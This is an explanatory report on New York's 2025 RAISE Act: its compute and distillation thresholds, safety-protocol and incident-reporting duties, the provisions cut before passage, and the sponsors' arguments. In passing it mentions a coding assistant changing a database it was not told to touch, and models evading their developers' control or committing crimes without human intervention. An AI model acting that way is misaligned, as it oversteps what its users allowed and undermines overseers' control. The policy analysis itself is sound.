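# Expert input and legislative debate on New York's RAISE Act, 2025

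## Background: the bill, its sponsors and how New York makes a law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that regulates companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models. The biggest of these companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the act. Both houses of the legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed on condition that the legislature replace most of the text with language close to that of SB 53, a 2025 California law. The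 legislature did so in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's bill followed California's SB 1047, an earlier safety bill for the most powerful models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after what MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) describes as major lobbying campaigns by the tech industry. One objection to SB 1047 had been that it would catch startups, so Bores set a spending threshold that, by his estimate, only about ten companies had reached. He explained this about a month before the June vote in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*. The host, Nathan Labenz, raised another common objection, that fifty states should not write fifty sets of AI rules. Bores agreed that Congress was the right body to write the rules, but said that neither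 Congress nor any state had passed any, so a New York law would not yet conflict with anything. He knew of about six states with similar bills in progress, whose sponsors shared a group chat, and he argued that one state had to go first so the others could copy its law.

### The sponsors

Bores represents part of Manhattan's East Side and won his seat in 2022. Before that he worked in technology for nearly a decade, including almost five years at Palantir, a data-analysis company. He started there as a data scientist and rose to lead much of its government business. He has a master's degree in computer science, specializing in machine learning. He told Labenz that voters in his district would probably not rank AI near the top of their concerns, and that most of his colleagues' AI bills dealt with existing harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. He wrote the RAISE Act to address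 dangers that might still be some way off, because few other legislators were working on them.

In an earlier bill to limit employers' claims on inventions that workers make in their own time, he copied a California law exactly. Tech companies ended up supporting the bill because it gave them no additional compliance work. In 2025 the governor pressed him with much the same argument for uniformity.

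Gounardes sponsored the bill in the Senate and eventually had sixteen co-sponsors, two of them Republicans, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). When Hochul signed it, he presented the law as proof that safety and innovation "don't have to be at odds" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)).

### Operations, costs and distillation

"Frontier model" usually means an AI model at the leading edge of scale and ability. A legal definition needs a threshold that someone can check, so the RAISE Act uses training compute, the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to build the model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights, then repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Each addition or multiplication in this process is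 an operation, and the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. The threshold measures the work done in training, not the size of the finished model. The two are easy to confuse, and on the podcast Bores himself several times said "parameters", a near-synonym for weights, where his bill refers to operations.

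The version that passed in June 2025 had a second test, in dollars. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the official text of that version, defined compute cost as the cost of computing for the final training run, as reasonably estimated by the developer from average published prices for cloud computing in the United States when training began. A company that owned its chips would therefore count what renting them would have cost, and it could leave out failed runs and early experiments. To count as a frontier model, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations in training and have a compute cost of more than $100 million. If the imaginary chips above rent for $2 an hour, the run costs about $56 million, so the model passes the first test but fails the second.

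Knowledge distillation complicates any rule based on a compute threshold. A developer puts many questions to a large model and trains a smaller model to reproduce its answers. The smaller model can come close to the large one in ability with far less computation, so it can stay under the threshold. Bores said the bill's distillation clause was largely a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models had startled the industry. Under the June text, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation had cost more than $5 million.

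Bores conceded that the clause would have missed the DeepSeek model that caused the stir. He said that model had learned from OpenAI's o1, which was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that he wanted the clause to cover its successors. The bill's duties applied to a "large developer", a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A company could reach that total with one very large model or, in Bores's example, with twenty distilled ones at $5 million each.

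The final law keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but has no cost test. It puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the definition no longer includes distilled models, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) points out.

### From introduction to passage

New York's legislature has two houses, an Assembly of 150 members and a Senate of 63. Both must pass the same text, so sponsors commonly introduce matching bills, one in each house. Bores introduced Assembly bill 6453 on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced the matching Senate bill, 6953, on 27 March. Each house gives a bill a number, sends it to a committee and prints it. When a sponsor amends the text, the house reprints it with a letter after the number, and people in Albany call each version a print.

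The RAISE Act had three prints: the original, an A print and a B print. The Assembly issued its A print on 16 May and the Senate on 3 June, and both issued the B print on 9 June. A letter or article from April 2025 may therefore criticize or praise a provision that the sponsors had removed by June. The B print, for example, no longer included the original's requirement for a yearly audit by an outside party.

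Committees do most of the screening of bills. Open States' *S 6953* (2025), a log of the Senate bill's progress, shows it in the Committee on Internet and Technology until 12 June, when it moved to Rules. The Assembly version went through Science and Technology, Codes, Ways and Means, and Rules, the last two on 11 and 12 June, according to Open States' *A 6453* (2025).

Legislators also receive written argument. In the sponsor's memo, which sets out a bill's purpose and justification, Bores wrote that an AI lab should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. Outside groups can send memos of support or opposition, and Bores asked the podcast's listeners to write some. Nobody cross-examines a memo's author, so memos are good evidence of what a group argued but much weaker evidence that it was right. After the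 governor acts, the memos and letters her office received go into a public file called the bill jacket, which the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* recommends to anyone researching a bill.

After committee, a bill must wait three days before a vote unless the governor waives this requirement with a "message of necessity". The RAISE Act's B print came out on 9 June and both houses voted on 12 June, so members had the final wording for about the minimum time. The Assembly set aside its own copy that day and passed the Senate's, so the law carries the Senate's number.

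### Late delivery and the chapter amendment

New York differs from other states in how a passed bill reaches the governor. The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or thirty if the legislature is out of session. That period starts only when the governor receives the bill, and the constitution sets no deadline for sending it. By long custom, the legislature waits until the governor asks for it. MultiState's 2025 article gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements, which lawmakers passed in June 2023 and Governor Hochul requested and vetoed on December 22. The RAISE Act reached her 180 days after it passed.

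The governor can veto a bill, sign it, or sign it with chapter amendments. Every bill she signs becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws (the RAISE Act is chapter 699 of 2025), and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes that chapter. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, gives a hypothetical example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the cut but does not want the headlines a veto would bring, so she signs the bill in return for a promise that the legislature will pass another early the next year setting the limit at $12,000.

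The governor, the leaders of both houses, the bill's sponsors and their staffs settle these deals in private. The public may see only an outline in the governor's signing memo until the second bill appears. The legislature is not legally required to keep its promise, though according to MultiState no legislature has yet broken one. The first bill remains the law until the governor signs the second.

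The RAISE Act's June text was to take effect ninety days after signing, which works out to 19 March 2026. Mondaq (2026) dates Hochul's signature on the amendment to 27 March, so on paper the June version was in force for eight days before the amendment replaced it and moved the start to 2027.

Both houses must pass any amendment a governor wants to a bill. If they refuse, she can veto the bill in the last days of December, and its sponsors have to start again in January. The legislature could override the veto with a two-thirds vote, but Bragg and Mellins (2024) found in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* that Democrats had held enough seats to do so for three sessions in a row and had never tried it against Governor Hochul. Richard Gottfried, who spent 52 years in the Assembly, called an override "the nuclear option". Bragg and Mellins counted chapter amendments to roughly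 one in seven of the bills sent to Hochul, twice the rate under her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo.

The changes can affect a bill's main provisions. Bragg and Mellins cite the LLC Transparency Act, which would have created a public database of the people behind limited liability companies. Hochul's office had the public database taken out, and Reinvent Albany, which had backed the bill, said it would have preferred a veto. The bill's sponsor, Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, who later co-sponsored the RAISE Act, disagreed, arguing that an amendment still moves an issue forward and that legislators can come back for the rest. Bragg and Mellins write that once part of a bill is law, advocates find it hard to stir up enthusiasm for passing the parts that were removed.

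Hochul responds to such criticism by saying that the legislature passes hundreds of bills in the last week or so of its session, leaving no time to negotiate them beforehand. Bores described the device to Labenz as an advantage over California's system, because the text could change if the technology changed between June and December. He offered to replace his definition of a frontier model if industry and academics agreed on a better one. Hochul signed the bill seven months later, and the definition was among the things she changed.

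| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces the bill in the Assembly (A6453) |
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces it in the Senate (S6953) |
| 9 June 2025 | Both houses issue the B print, the last version before the vote |
| 12 June 2025 | Senate and Assembly pass S6953-B |
| 9 December 2025 | The legislature delivers the bill to Hochul |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it, with chapter amendments agreed |
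| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment |
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect |

### The kinds of evidence

The bill's three printed versions show what the sponsors proposed and what they gave up before the vote. The case for the bill appears in the sponsors' memos, press releases and interviews, and in statements by researchers who backed them. The sponsors cited scientific assessments and company documents, including the International AI Safety Report and OpenAI's findings on biological threats, both of which appear in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. Companies, policy analysts and trade groups such as NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, raised objections and gave some cost estimates. The floor proceedings of 12 June record members' questions and votes. Hochul negotiated in private, so the evidence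 for that stage is mostly press reporting and her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. Readers can also compare the enacted texts of New York's and California's laws.

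## What the bill required, and what was cut before the vote

The RAISE Act was seven printed pages long when Gounardes introduced it in March 2025 and five when the legislature passed it in June. The sponsors removed the yearly outside audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. About a month before the vote, Bores had called both core to the bill.

### The duties in the B print

Most of the duties applied before a large developer could "deploy" a frontier model. The New York State Senate's text of the B print defined deploying as using the model or making it foreseeably available to others, except for training, evaluation and compliance with other laws. Using a model internally for any other purpose therefore counted as deploying it, even without public release. Bores told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted internal use covered because he thought more of the risk was now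 coming from it.

Before deployment, the developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe reasonable measures that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. It also had to describe reasonable protections against unauthorized access or misuse, including by "sophisticated actors". Bores said this phrase covered hostile states, and that ordinary corporate security for such models was probably not enough.

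The protocol also had to explain in detail how the company would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The tests had to cover whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model. They also had to cover whether the model could evade its developer's or user's control. The company had to name senior staff responsible for compliance.

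The bill did not prescribe any particular test. Bores said the companies would largely evaluate themselves, with the outside audit and the word "reasonable" as checks. That word would rule out a protocol in which a company simply announced that it did not care about safety. The B print kept the word but dropped the audit.

The developer had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It could redact the published copy to protect public safety, trade secrets, confidential information, the privacy of employees or customers, and anything else that state or federal law controls. State officials could ask for a fuller copy, with redactions only where federal law required them. That clause names the attorney general twice, apparently because the sponsors edited it in a hurry. The law firm Hunton's summary,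 *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), interprets it as letting the attorney general see the unredacted protocol on request.

The developer also had to record its specific tests and their results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. It had to keep those records, and an unredacted protocol, while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. Earlier prints let the auditor see any unredacted material the audit required. The B print kept the record-keeping duty but gave no outside party a right to read the test records, although the attorney general could presumably demand them in a lawsuit.

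Beyond the paperwork, the developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it could not deploy a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill set no probability at which a risk became unreasonable. Labenz gave the example of a model with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that killed ten million people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths, but nobody can measure such a chance with any confidence. Bores answered that courts have long applied a "reasonable person" standard where a legislature cannot spell everything out, and that specific instructions would be out of date within months.

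Bores explained the ban by comparing AI developers to cigarette companies that knew their product caused cancer and sold it anyway. He said a company should not release a model if its own tests showed a massive risk. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) likewise describes a ban on releasing a model that the developer itself determines to be too dangerous. The text of the ban was broader, because it did not depend on what the developer had found or believed. A court could have held a risk unreasonable even if the company's own tests had not revealed it.

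The ban applied equally to companies that publish their model weights. Labenz thought it would be harder on them in practice, since anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals and the developer cannot stop them. Bores did not dispute that open release carries its own risks. He said companies should take them into account like any others, and that as far as he could tell no existing product came near the threshold.

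After deployment, the developer had to review its protocol every year and publish any material changes. It had to report each safety incident to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security within 72 hours of learning of it or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The report had to include only the date, the reasons the event qualified as a safety incident and a short description. The developer could not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements in or about any of these documents.

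Only the attorney general could enforce the act. She could ask a court for an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, depending on severity. The B print barred private lawsuits under the act but left people free to sue under other laws.

### Critical harm

Almost every duty depended on the term "critical harm". In the B print it meant "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Bores said the word "materially" protected a developer whose model offered no more help with a nuclear weapon than a Google search would.

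The harm also had to come about in one of two ways. One was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other was conduct by an AI model that had "no meaningful human intervention" and would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or consist of soliciting or aiding such a crime. Labenz called this second route "automated crime", and Bores said he would adopt the phrase. This route left out most ordinary misuse. If a hacker directed a model through each step of an attack, the damage would not count, however large, but it could count if the model carried out the same attack on its own.

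A separate clause covered harm inflicted by another person, which is how a weapon would normally cause harm. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in causing it, the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. Hunton's summary omits this clause but gives the rest of the definition.

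The clause was much easier to satisfy in the earlier prints. The original and the A print required only that the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen and killed several hundred people, the attorney general would have had to show under the March wording that the model was a substantial help. Under the June wording she would also have had to show that the attack was a probable consequence of the developer's conduct. A developer could reply that hardly any of its millions of users will ever attempt such a thing, so no single attack is probable. A court might have rejected that argument, but the March wording gave no opening for it.

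### Safety incidents

A "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event:

- a frontier model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested;
- someone stealing, misappropriating, maliciously using or gaining unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or the accidental release or escape of those weights;
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including controls on modifying the model;
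- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

An event of these four kinds counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Labenz noted that the first kind alone would cover things that happen all the time, such as when a friend's coding assistant got stuck and changed a database it had no instructions to touch. Bores replied that the critical harm condition would exclude this. He also excluded the case of an employee who forgets to log out and leaves code on a screen where a janitor sees it, which he contrasted with China stealing the code.

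Labenz recalled that Microsoft had launched an early version of its Bing chatbot in India and a few other countries without, he thought, going through the safety approval process it had agreed with OpenAI. Bores was less sure whether a similar lapse with a more powerful model would count. He said it "might", depending on the feature and how closely the company had monitored its use. Companies would initially make this judgment themselves, within 72 hours.

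The original and the A print listed only the four kinds of event. A developer whose model had already contributed to a disaster would have had to report it only if it fit one of them. The B print added known cases of critical harm to the list, one of the few amendments that increased what developers had to do.

### A worked example

Suppose Company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the final training run would have cost $150 million at average published cloud prices. The model passes both tests for a frontier model. Because Company A has trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million doing so, it is a large developer with all of the duties above.

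Company A pays 75 cents per 10^18 operations. At that price, a run reaches 10^26 operations after $75 million but does not reach $100 million until about 1.33 × 10^26 operations, so the dollar test decides whether the bill applies. The two tests coincide only at $1 per 10^18 operations. At any lower price, the dollar test is harder to meet, and further price drops would have let larger and larger models fall outside the bill.

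Company B then spends $6 million using knowledge distillation to make a smaller model from Company A's, and it has spent nothing else on training. The smaller model counts as a frontier model because the distillation cost more than $5 million. But Company B has no duties under the bill, because its $6 million in spending on frontier models is below the $100 million threshold for a large developer.

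This result fits poorly with Bores's aim of covering DeepSeek's successors. Labenz recalled that DeepSeek put the cost of one of its models at about $6 million. A newcomer that distilled a single model at that price would, like Company B, have had no obligations even though its model met the definition. The clause mainly affected companies that had already spent heavily, such as Company A. If Company A had made the $6 million model, it would have needed a protocol, tests and incident reports for that model too.

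If the distillation costs $3 million, the small model is not a frontier model, no matter who makes it. It would have been one under the earlier prints, which set no minimum cost for distilled models. Those prints put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer, which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that. Company B would have been exempt either way. Company A would have owed the full set of duties on its $3 million model under the A print and none under the B print. MultiState notes that developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their flagship models, so this change could have exempted real products.

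The clause also covered only models distilled directly from a model that met the main test of 10^26 operations and $100 million. If Company C distilled a model from Company B's $6 million model, the new model would count as a frontier model only if it met the main test itself.

The bill exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent that" they were engaging in academic research. An accredited university that trained a $150 million model for research would have been exempt, but it could have lost the exemption if it began selling access to the model. Bores said the bill was aimed at the commercial pressure to skip a safety plan, and that he did not see the same incentive in academic research.

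Finally, if Company A sells all intellectual property rights in its model, including the right to resell it, the buyer becomes the large developer even if it has never trained a model, but a customer that only licenses the model does not. The same rule would probably apply to a company that bought the university's model, so a developer could not avoid the bill by having a university train its commercial model. Read literally, the rule might also have applied to someone who bought all rights to Company B's $6 million model, because it refers to a transfer by "a person" and not by a large developer. The sponsors probably did not intend to give that buyer duties that Company B never had.

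### What changed between the prints

The table compares the New York State Senate's original print, its A print and the version that passed.

| Provision | Original, 27 March | A print, 3 June | B print, 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly third-party audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes, with notice to each new employee | No |
| Protocol before training, for a company about to become a large developer | Yes, published | Yes, sent to the state only | No |
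| $5 million floor | In the definition of a large developer | Same | In the definition of a distilled frontier model |
| Compute cost | Cost of training | Same, at published prices | Final training run only |
| Crimes by an AI model | "Limited human intervention" | Same | "No meaningful human intervention" |
| Harm by another person | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Same | Counts if the developer was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |
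| Safety incident | Four kinds of event | Same | Same, plus known critical harm |
| Maximum fines, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of total compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | Same, according to severity |
| Recipient of protocols and incident reports | Attorney general | Division of Homeland Security | Both |
| Changes to the protocol that require republication | Any | Any | Material ones |
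| Rules against shifting liability by contract or corporate structure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exemption where a federal contract strictly conflicts | Yes | No | No |
| Stated link to New York | None | Model developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same |

The A print lowered the maximum fines for the biggest developers. The original print had set them at 5 and 15 percent of what a developer had spent on training frontier models, and the A print replaced these with flat amounts of $10 million and $30 million. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximums fell from $50 million and $150 million to a fifth of those amounts. They stayed the same for a developer that had spent $200 million and rose for one that had spent between $100 million and $200 million. The flat amounts also meant that developers no longer had to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every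 year.

Without the rule on protocols before training, the bill no longer affected a company until it had trained a frontier model and wanted to use it. The B print also moved the bill away from regulating training by cutting "creation" from the definition of critical harm, which had covered a developer's "creation, use, storage, or release" of a model.

It is harder to say whose comments produced these changes, because the bill's prints don't record who asked for them. Bores, the bill's sponsor, said that he began with the public criticism of California's SB 1047 and accepted perhaps 95 percent of it. He said he then sent a draft to five or six major AI companies, asked for the objections they would not give up, rewrote it, and sent it out again around December 2024. He estimated that he had incorporated about 90 percent of the industry's comments. He also said that roughly equal numbers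 of comments asked for more specific rules and for less direction from the government. He gave these figures in an interview in which he wanted to show that the bill was already a compromise.

Most of the changes with practical weight between March and June reduced what developers had to do or what they could lose. There were two smaller exceptions. The A print expanded the testing requirement to include running a model with more computing power and the possibility that it might evade control, and the B print added known critical harm to the incident reports. Those look more like suggestions from people worried about AI risk than from companies. If the companies' influence on the text came through Bores's drafts, most of it came before March, and the early June cuts were an additional round.

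### The audits

The original bill and the A print would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and would have reported on the developer's compliance, its internal controls and any failures the auditor found. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report, and the developer would then have had to publish it with redactions.

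Bores compared the bill's audit requirement to SOC 2, a security audit in which a private firm examines a company's controls. He pointed out that the companies the bill covered already required SOC 2 audits of their suppliers. Labenz worried that the few organizations able to test frontier models depended on the AI companies' goodwill for access, and he knew from talking to these organizations how carefully they chose their public words. Bores agreed that this was a risk. The state would not license the auditors, and the bill required only that they be independent and follow best practices. He preferred to see how the market developed before adding rules.

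So the audit was open to criticism from people who wanted a stronger one and from companies that would have had to pay for it. MultiState reports concerns about both cost and effectiveness, and adds that California's expert working group recommended third-party assessment in the same week. It gives no explanation from Bores for dropping the audits. On 24 June he discussed the amendments on an Albany radio program, which described the bill as "curtailed" (Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025)).

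The cut came late enough to confuse people. On 5 June, four days before the B print came out, the podcast episode *Tame the Beast Now* (2025), with Bores as its guest, still advertised "safety, audit, and whistleblower guardrails". After the vote, the Assembly's press release still described third-party review, although the text it had passed did not require any. That text mentioned third parties in only three places: as people a developer might make a model available to, as people who should be able to replicate the developer's tests, and as people the protocol should "enable" to comply with the act. The last mention appears to be left over from a clause in the earlier prints that would have let an outsider check whether a company was following its protocol.

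### The whistleblower section

The A print barred a large developer and its contractors from stopping an employee from disclosing certain information to the company or the attorney general, or retaliating against an employee who did. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if they broke no law. An employee could ask a court for an injunction, and the company could have to pay the employee up to $10,000 per violation. Bores told Labenz that $10,000 was nothing to companies of this size and that he would have liked a much higher figure, but that it was the usual amount in New York and an attempt to raise it for another offense had failed.

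Bores explained this cut by saying that "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the section was already covered by the New York Labor Law, according to MultiState. Section 740 of that law protects private-sector workers from retaliation. Caffera (2021), in *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*, explains that Governor Hochul signed a broader version of it in October 2021. Under the amendment, an employee need only "reasonably believe" that the employer is violating the law or endangering public health and safety. The amendment also expanded the categories of people protected and the public bodies to which they can report, and it required employers to post a notice of these rights. Epstein Becker Green's *Whistleblower protections for employees expand in New York* gives January 2022 as the start date and notes that the earlier law was limited to health care fraud and concerns about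 health and safety.

In May, Bores told Labenz that the section's only addition to existing law would be protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that might not be illegal. That claim is fairly accurate. Section 740 already protected a worker who reasonably believed that something endangered public health and safety, as a biological weapon plainly does. The RAISE Act would also have made some behavior newly illegal, such as deploying a model without a protocol, and section 740 covers workers who report violations of law too.

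The "if not all" is more doubtful, because critical harm included $1 billion of property damage with no injuries, and a worker who warned of a purely financial catastrophe might have had trouble calling it a danger to public health and safety. The A print also explicitly protected unpaid advisers and corporate officers. It barred companies from preventing a disclosure as well as from punishing one afterward, which directly addressed confidentiality agreements that could silence a worker without any retaliation.

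## The sponsors' case and the researchers who endorsed it

In May 2025, *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, an opinion piece by Bores and Gounardes in the political magazine City & State, listed the same four responsibilities as the sponsor's memo: a safety plan, a third-party audit, disclosure of critical safety incidents and protection for workers who flag risks. A few weeks later, the sponsors cut the audit and the whistleblower section. On the day of the vote, in a release that the New York State Senate published, Gounardes listed three things: companies would publish protocols and risk evaluations, they would disclose serious incidents, and the attorney general could seek penalties. His reasons for wanting the bill had hardly changed since May, and some sentences were identical.

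### The argument for a legal minimum

The sponsors argued that AI could cause severe harm within a few years. They said the leading companies acknowledged this and had promised safeguards, but that nothing forced the companies to keep those promises and competition gave them a reason to break them. They concluded that the state should require a basic set of safeguards from every company at the frontier.

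The sponsors relied on outside authorities for their claims about AI's dangers. In City & State they cited warnings from AI developers, scientists and international bodies about cyberattacks, biological weapons and severe financial harm, and they quoted findings from OpenAI, the International AI Safety Report and the firm Apollo Research. They also cited a March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a temporary pause in AI development. Bores told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that he had a deep background in the subject for a legislator but did not claim to be the foremost safety researcher. He wanted the bill to defer to people who do that work every day.

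The sponsors' examples went well beyond what the bill covered. They mentioned surveillance in China and scams run from Cambodia, and in June Gounardes added "large-scale labour market impacts" from the International AI Safety Report. None of these would normally have met the definition of critical harm, which required a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The sponsors also cited cyberattacks in the May article and in the July and August releases. Yet Bores told Labenz that the bill did not require companies to consider cyber risk, because "maybe that ship has sailed". But the bill could have covered a cyberattack that a model carried out by itself. Of the dangers the sponsors listed, biological weapons fitted the bill best.

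Bores illustrated the pressure to drop safeguards with a scenario in which a company has written a safety plan, finds itself two months behind in the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work), and decides to skip a test. He blamed quarterly profits, and said the companies covered would almost all be publicly traded, "with some extremely well funded exceptions". The exceptions included OpenAI and Anthropic, both private in 2025, so quarterly reporting can't be the main source of the pressure. The scenario doesn't depend on quarterly reporting, because a private company can also fall two months behind. In City & State, the sponsors went further and wrote that some companies were already starting to put profits over safety, but they did not name any.

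Gounardes overstated the bill's effect when he said in June that it ensured "no one has an incentive to cut corners". A fine of up to $30 million would weaken the incentive for a company that spends far more than that on one model, but it could hardly remove it. Labenz made this point on the podcast, noting that large companies had settled lawsuits of about that size just to be rid of them. Bores said that companies would make decisions about societal risks separately from fines in the eight figures, and that the bill mainly required them to write things down in advance, knowing that someone would check their work. A month later, the sponsors removed the bill's provision for the auditor who would have done this.

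Finally, the sponsors argued that a state should act. Bores, who would have preferred a federal law, told WXXI News (2025) four days after the vote that "the feds are taking their time" and that states could experiment in the meantime. The AI company Anthropic had similarly written that urgency might require individual states to develop the rules.

In May, congressional Republicans proposed to block states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which gave the sponsors a reason to hurry. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (Gounardes, 2025), Gounardes and Bores jointly said that nobody could declare AI "safe" and then leave it unmonitored for a decade. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired the state Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, and more than fifty other New York legislators wrote to the Speaker of the US House to oppose the proposal. The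 US Senate removed the proposal from the budget bill on 1 July.

### What the companies had already promised

Bores relied heavily on the companies' own promises as evidence that the safeguards were sensible and affordable. He told Labenz that the bill's requirements were largely in line with commitments companies had made during the Biden administration, and that many companies already met them, "if not to the exact letter of the law close to the spirit". He said much the same in May to Pluribus News, which covers state legislatures.

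The best-known of these commitments date from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, promised at the White House to have outside experts help test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Several companies later published plans for handling severe risks, and these plans resemble the protocol in the RAISE Act.

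Bores also counted the third-party audit among the voluntary commitments, but it matches them less closely. The companies had promised to let independent experts test their models, whereas the audit in the bill's early prints would have had an outsider check every year whether the company was obeying the law. The companies also had not promised to report incidents to New York within 72 hours or to let a court decide whether a release was too risky.

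The sponsors argued that the law was needed even if companies already did what it required, because a company could abandon a voluntary plan at any time. Gounardes pointed out in the June release that there was "no legal requirement" behind the existing plans. This is a fair argument, but it weakens the claim that the bill would cost companies almost nothing. A company writes and interprets its own voluntary plan and can revise it, whereas under the RAISE Act the attorney general could have sued over what "reasonable" meant. Such a suit could be expensive even for a company that had followed its plan.

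The sponsors added to this argument during the summer, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), Gounardes and Bores said this proved that talk of such safeguards being impossible or bad for business "was always a lie". The signatures are decent evidence that the companies thought they could meet rules of this kind. They are weaker evidence that the companies were willing to, because the code is one way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether they sign or not.

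In late September the sponsors used California's SB 53 in the same way, in the New York State Senate release *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*. They could now say that a large state had enacted similar duties. But relying on California's law as proof also made it easier to ask why New York needed a different one.

### Seatbelts, cigarettes and bank security

Gounardes opened his statement on 12 June by asking parents whether they would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. The comparison presents the bill as ordinary product safety. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks that safety rules kill industries, since people still buy cars, but it describes the problem less well. Engineers learned what seatbelts do from many crashes, while in June 2025 there were no cases of critical harm to study. The bill also did not specify an equivalent of a seatbelt,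 because each company would have designed its own safeguards. And the child in the car suggests a child using a chatbot, which the bill did not regulate.

Bores preferred comparisons to companies that hid what they knew. He cited cigarette makers, and also oil companies that had known for decades that their products were changing the climate and denied it. Labenz objected that smokers choose to smoke. Bores answered that he used AI every day and did not mean that using it was like smoking. His point was about companies whose own tests show a danger. Labenz's objection does not apply to the oil example, because climate change harms people who never bought the oil, just as a pandemic would harm people who had never used the model.

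Both examples fit a law against concealment, and the bill included a rule against false statements. But the AI companies of 2025 were not behaving much like tobacco companies. OpenAI had published the finding about biological threats that the sponsors quoted in City & State and in the June release, and Anthropic had published the warning that time was running out. The sponsors must be worried that companies might stop publishing such things as competition grows or the findings get worse. That is reasonable, but the history of tobacco does not show how likely it is.

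Later in 2025, Bores drew a closer comparison in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, to cybersecurity laws that require companies to run security programs, document them and notify the authorities of breaches. "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware," he wrote. The laws had formalized what responsible companies already did. They have nearly the same structure as the RAISE Act, and the example addresses the threat that companies would pull their models out of New York. But data breaches happen constantly, so regulators can learn from the reports, while reports under the RAISE Act would be rare if the bill worked or if companies interpreted "safety incident" narrowly.

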